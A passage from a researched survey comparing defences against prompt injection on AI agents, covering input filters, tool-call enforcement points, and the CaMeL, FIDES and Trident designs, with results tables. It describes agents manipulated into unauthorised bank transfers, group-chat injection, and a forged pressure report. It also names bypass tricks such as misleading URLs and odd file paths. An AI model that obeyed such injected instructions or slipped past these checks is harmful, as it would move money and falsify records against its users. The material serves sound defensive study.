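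*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested an enforcement point in a public contest. Participants tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, and the enforcement point, fixed software outside the model, checked each transfer the agent proposed.

| Policy | Attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive: high limits and any recipient | 788 | 588 (74.6%) |
| Restrictive: no capabilities and a limit of $0 | 879 | 0 |

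In several sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and the software still refused it. This supports the claim that a check can work after the model has failed. The refusals are weak evidence that the software is useful, because an agent with no capabilities and no money to spend can't make legitimate transfers either. Participants also chose which level to attempt, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software.

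Uchibeke's guarantee that no call can skip the check holds only if the agent framework runs the check every time, which the algorithm alone can't prove. *Trident* has computer-verified proofs, but they too assume complete mediation. A proof about the decision-making software doesn't establish that a company has connected all its tools to it.

The usual reply is to add more enforcement points. Uchibeke compares a rule on tool calls with a sandbox, which isolates running software. If an agent with a $100 limit tries to charge $500 through a permitted payment service, a sandbox lets the request through, but the rule stops it. If the agent runs unfamiliar code, the rule may let the code start, but the sandbox limits which files and networks the code can reach. With both, the third premise is realistic for the shop's refund agent. It is much harder to meet for a general coding agent, which is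 useful largely because it can run whatever code it writes.

### Deciding from facts an attacker can't change

The fourth premise holds for a refund's destination because the shop has a trusted record of the card. It can fail if the software treats an attacker's text as trustworthy.

In Zhao and colleagues' OpenClaw deployment, all 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded against all five models. The software passed each group member's message to the model in the same role as the user's own requests, although it labelled tool results separately. A stranger who had never been authorised to message the agent privately could therefore give it orders in a group. A check on whether the user had requested an action would have relied on the same false label. The remedy is to verify who wrote each message, which is a form of input analysis.

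Other decisions have no parameters to check. The O'Reilly essay's example is judging whether an email is a phishing attempt. The essay says a model must make this judgement and recommends limiting the consequences through reversible actions and human review. An email agent could move suspicious messages to a folder instead of deleting them.

### Filters and action checks against the same attacks

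Most studies test either filters or checks on actions, which makes the two hard to compare. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) tested both on the same 13 tasks. It ran 156 attacks per defence on each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The filters were a warning in the prompt, spotlighting (marking untrusted text) and a detector (the same model instructed to look for attacks). The strongest check on actions gave the agent only the permissions its task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

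| Defence | Successful attacks, 1.5B | Successful attacks, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Careful checks on parameter values | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
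| Task-bound permissions | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Task-bound permissions, spotlighting and a detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

Task-bound permissions also helped when there was no attack. Without a defence, the smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40% of ordinary tasks. The permissions eliminated these errors, so the model completed more tasks. The filters did not prevent most of the errors.

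With the larger model, however, the filters did better than task-bound permissions, stopping every attack without reducing usefulness. This is direct evidence against discarding filters, although the test favoured them by using fixed attacks instead of adaptive ones like those of Nasr and colleagues. For these attacks, the larger model's results also didn't support the assumption in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation that filters weaken as an attacker keeps trying.

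All 12 attacks that got past task-bound permissions on the larger model came from one task. The agent had permission to write a pressure report, and the attacker made it write a false one. Stricter parameter checks wouldn't help, because the tool and the file were both correct. This harm scores only 3 out of 10 on the study's scale, but the scale depends on the tool and not on what the agent writes. If operators at an industrial plant relied on the report, a false pressure reading could be far more serious.

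A check on actions can also fail because its code is flawed or its rules are incomplete. Aljumaily and colleagues prepared 33 variations on their attacks, using tricks like misleading web addresses and unusual file paths. A list of permitted tools would have let through 27 of them, simple parameter checks 18, careful parameter checks 6, and task-bound permissions 1. In a simulation of a fully compromised model, average harm under task-bound permissions was 0.69 out of 10 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and 3.21 when that chance was 40%. Adding human review reduced the harm but didn't make up for missing rules.

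### From CaMeL to Trident

A third approach limits how far untrusted text can influence the agent's plan. CaMeL, published in 2025, is the best-known early design. One model writes a program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts values from that data. Software then tracks where each value came from and blocks tool calls that break its rules. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

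Later researchers extended the design and found limits to it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) to groups of agents. The second paper notes that developers must document the format of every tool's results in advance, because the model writes its program before seeing any results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in new tests CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but its usefulness fell sharply. With the checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model.

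CaMeL has particular trouble when the agent must read something before it knows what to do. In an example from *Trident*, a user's manager has forwarded an email from a caterer, and the user asks the agent to deal with the requests in it and pay the invoice. The agent can't plan the task without knowing what the email says, but the email might include an attacker's bank details.

Trident divides the work among three models. A planner chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text. A data model reads the email and has no tools. A policy model writes the task's permissions from the user's request and the organisation's rules before any model reads the email. Fixed software checks the output of all three.

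The planner learns about the email only through questions with a limited set of answers. Whether the email contains an invoice is a yes-or-no question, which can convey one bit of information. Which of three known vendors sent it can convey log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Longer text, such as a drafted reply, stays sealed, so the planner can pass it to a tool but can't read it. The administrator sets an influence budget *β* for these answers and a feedback budget *σ* for signals such as whether a call failed. If everything except the attacker's text stays the same, that text can produce at most this many different sequences of visible steps:

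⌊2^(*β* + *σ*)⌋

With only the two questions above and no feedback, the limit is six, because one question has two possible answers and the other has three. The payment must also go to an account in the company's vendor records, so an account number in the email can't redirect it. The amount comes from the email, but the rules cap it at $5,000.

In practice the limit is loose. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow almost 17 million sequences, and one of them could be harmful. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, so the measured security came from the rules, human review and sealing the text.

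The researchers built a benchmark called ReplanInject. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the agent's plan depends on the content it reads. FIDES is another design that labels untrusted data and hides it from the planner. The following results are for GPT-4.1 under attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks if the user rejects every visible attack | Successful attacks if the user approves everything |
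|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but often stopped the task as well. In 574 of 1,215 runs, which included runs with and without attacks, it denied a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of tasks and Trident completed 64.4%, but FIDES asked for approval more often and let through more attacks when the user approved everything.

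Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and only 6% to 9% of those requests showed the attacker's call. People may approve such requests out of habit, so the zero in the table is optimistic. Trident also cost more to run, at $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with $0.045 or less for an undefended agent. The researchers avoided the latest models because training has made those more resistant to standard attacks, so their results don't show how much protection Trident would add to a leading model from late 2026.

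The hardest requests were those like "do what this email says". Across the four models tested, attacks on these tasks succeeded 13.9% to 27.8% of the time when the user approved everything. An attacker's instruction in the email looks just like the instructions the user asked the agent to follow, and *Trident* argues that no policy can always tell them apart. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a similar pattern in AgentDojo, where four separate systems left nearly the same few cases unsolved. In one, the user told the agent to follow a document that contained an instruction to make a payment. The paper interprets these cases as a limit of information tracking, since the user has given the document's author authority over the agent.

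### Judging content and tracing origins

"Analysis of inputs" can mean content screening, which tries to judge whether a piece of text is hostile, or provenance tracking, which records where the text came from and limits what it may influence, without judging what it says. The case for using questions about actions instead is much stronger against content screening than against provenance tracking, because an attacker can reword an instruction indefinitely but can't easily change which account sent it.

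Provenance tracking is often part of the check on actions. Trident needs it to distinguish an account number in the vendor records from one in an email, and ROPE needs it to determine which values an agent may use. If input analysis includes provenance tracking, questions about actions cannot fully replace it, because many of the best checks on actions would stop working without provenance tracking.

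If the analysis of inputs means only content screening, questions about actions can almost replace it for some actions. When the payment service accepts only the card on the order, a filter adds almost no protection against a refund to a stranger's card. It may still stop a note requesting that refund from distorting the agent's reply or leading the agent to use other tools. For an agent that writes reports or follows instructions in documents, screening can prevent harm that no fixed rule would catch.

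The conclusion is similar for data poisoning. A check on actions can stop a backdoored model's calls, but a lasting repair still requires studying the training data.

### Advice from OpenAI, governments and OWASP

None of the main institutional guides concludes that questions about actions can replace the analysis of inputs. OpenAI's guide comes closest to putting actions first. It advises security teams to trace the path from untrusted text to a consequential effect and find an independent boundary that limits that effect. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the code tells the agent to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. Rules on the code repository block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but can't merge it. The guide still says that "No single control layer can determine that an action is safe", and it counts instructions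 to the model as one of its layers.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies put more emphasis on inputs. They recommend validating everything an agent receives and using injection filters, but describe these measures as a partial remedy. They also want controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, and designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. They suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. The O'Reilly essay rejects that approach as a final check because hostile text could manipulate the second model too.

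OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes risks from inputs, such as goal hijacking, in which hidden prompts redirect an agent, and risks from actions, such as the misuse of legitimate tools and the abuse of identities and privileges (OWASP, 2025). According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, it also includes memory poisoning and the exploitation of people's trust in agents, a risk that a check on tool calls may miss entirely. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the recommended measures include strict input validation, minimal privileges, human oversight and "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs.

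Uchibeke claims that checks before each tool call fully or partly cover eight of OWASP's ten risks. That figure is unreliable because the table behind it omits at least four of OWASP's categories, including memory poisoning and the exploitation of trust.

The guides differ most on which tasks to give an agent. OpenAI accepts consequential tasks if independent controls limit what the agent can do, and suggests expanding its powers as evidence accumulates that those controls work. The government agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Following their advice would reduce the loss from any attack that got past both the filters and the checks, but it would also rule out many of the tasks companies now want agents to do.
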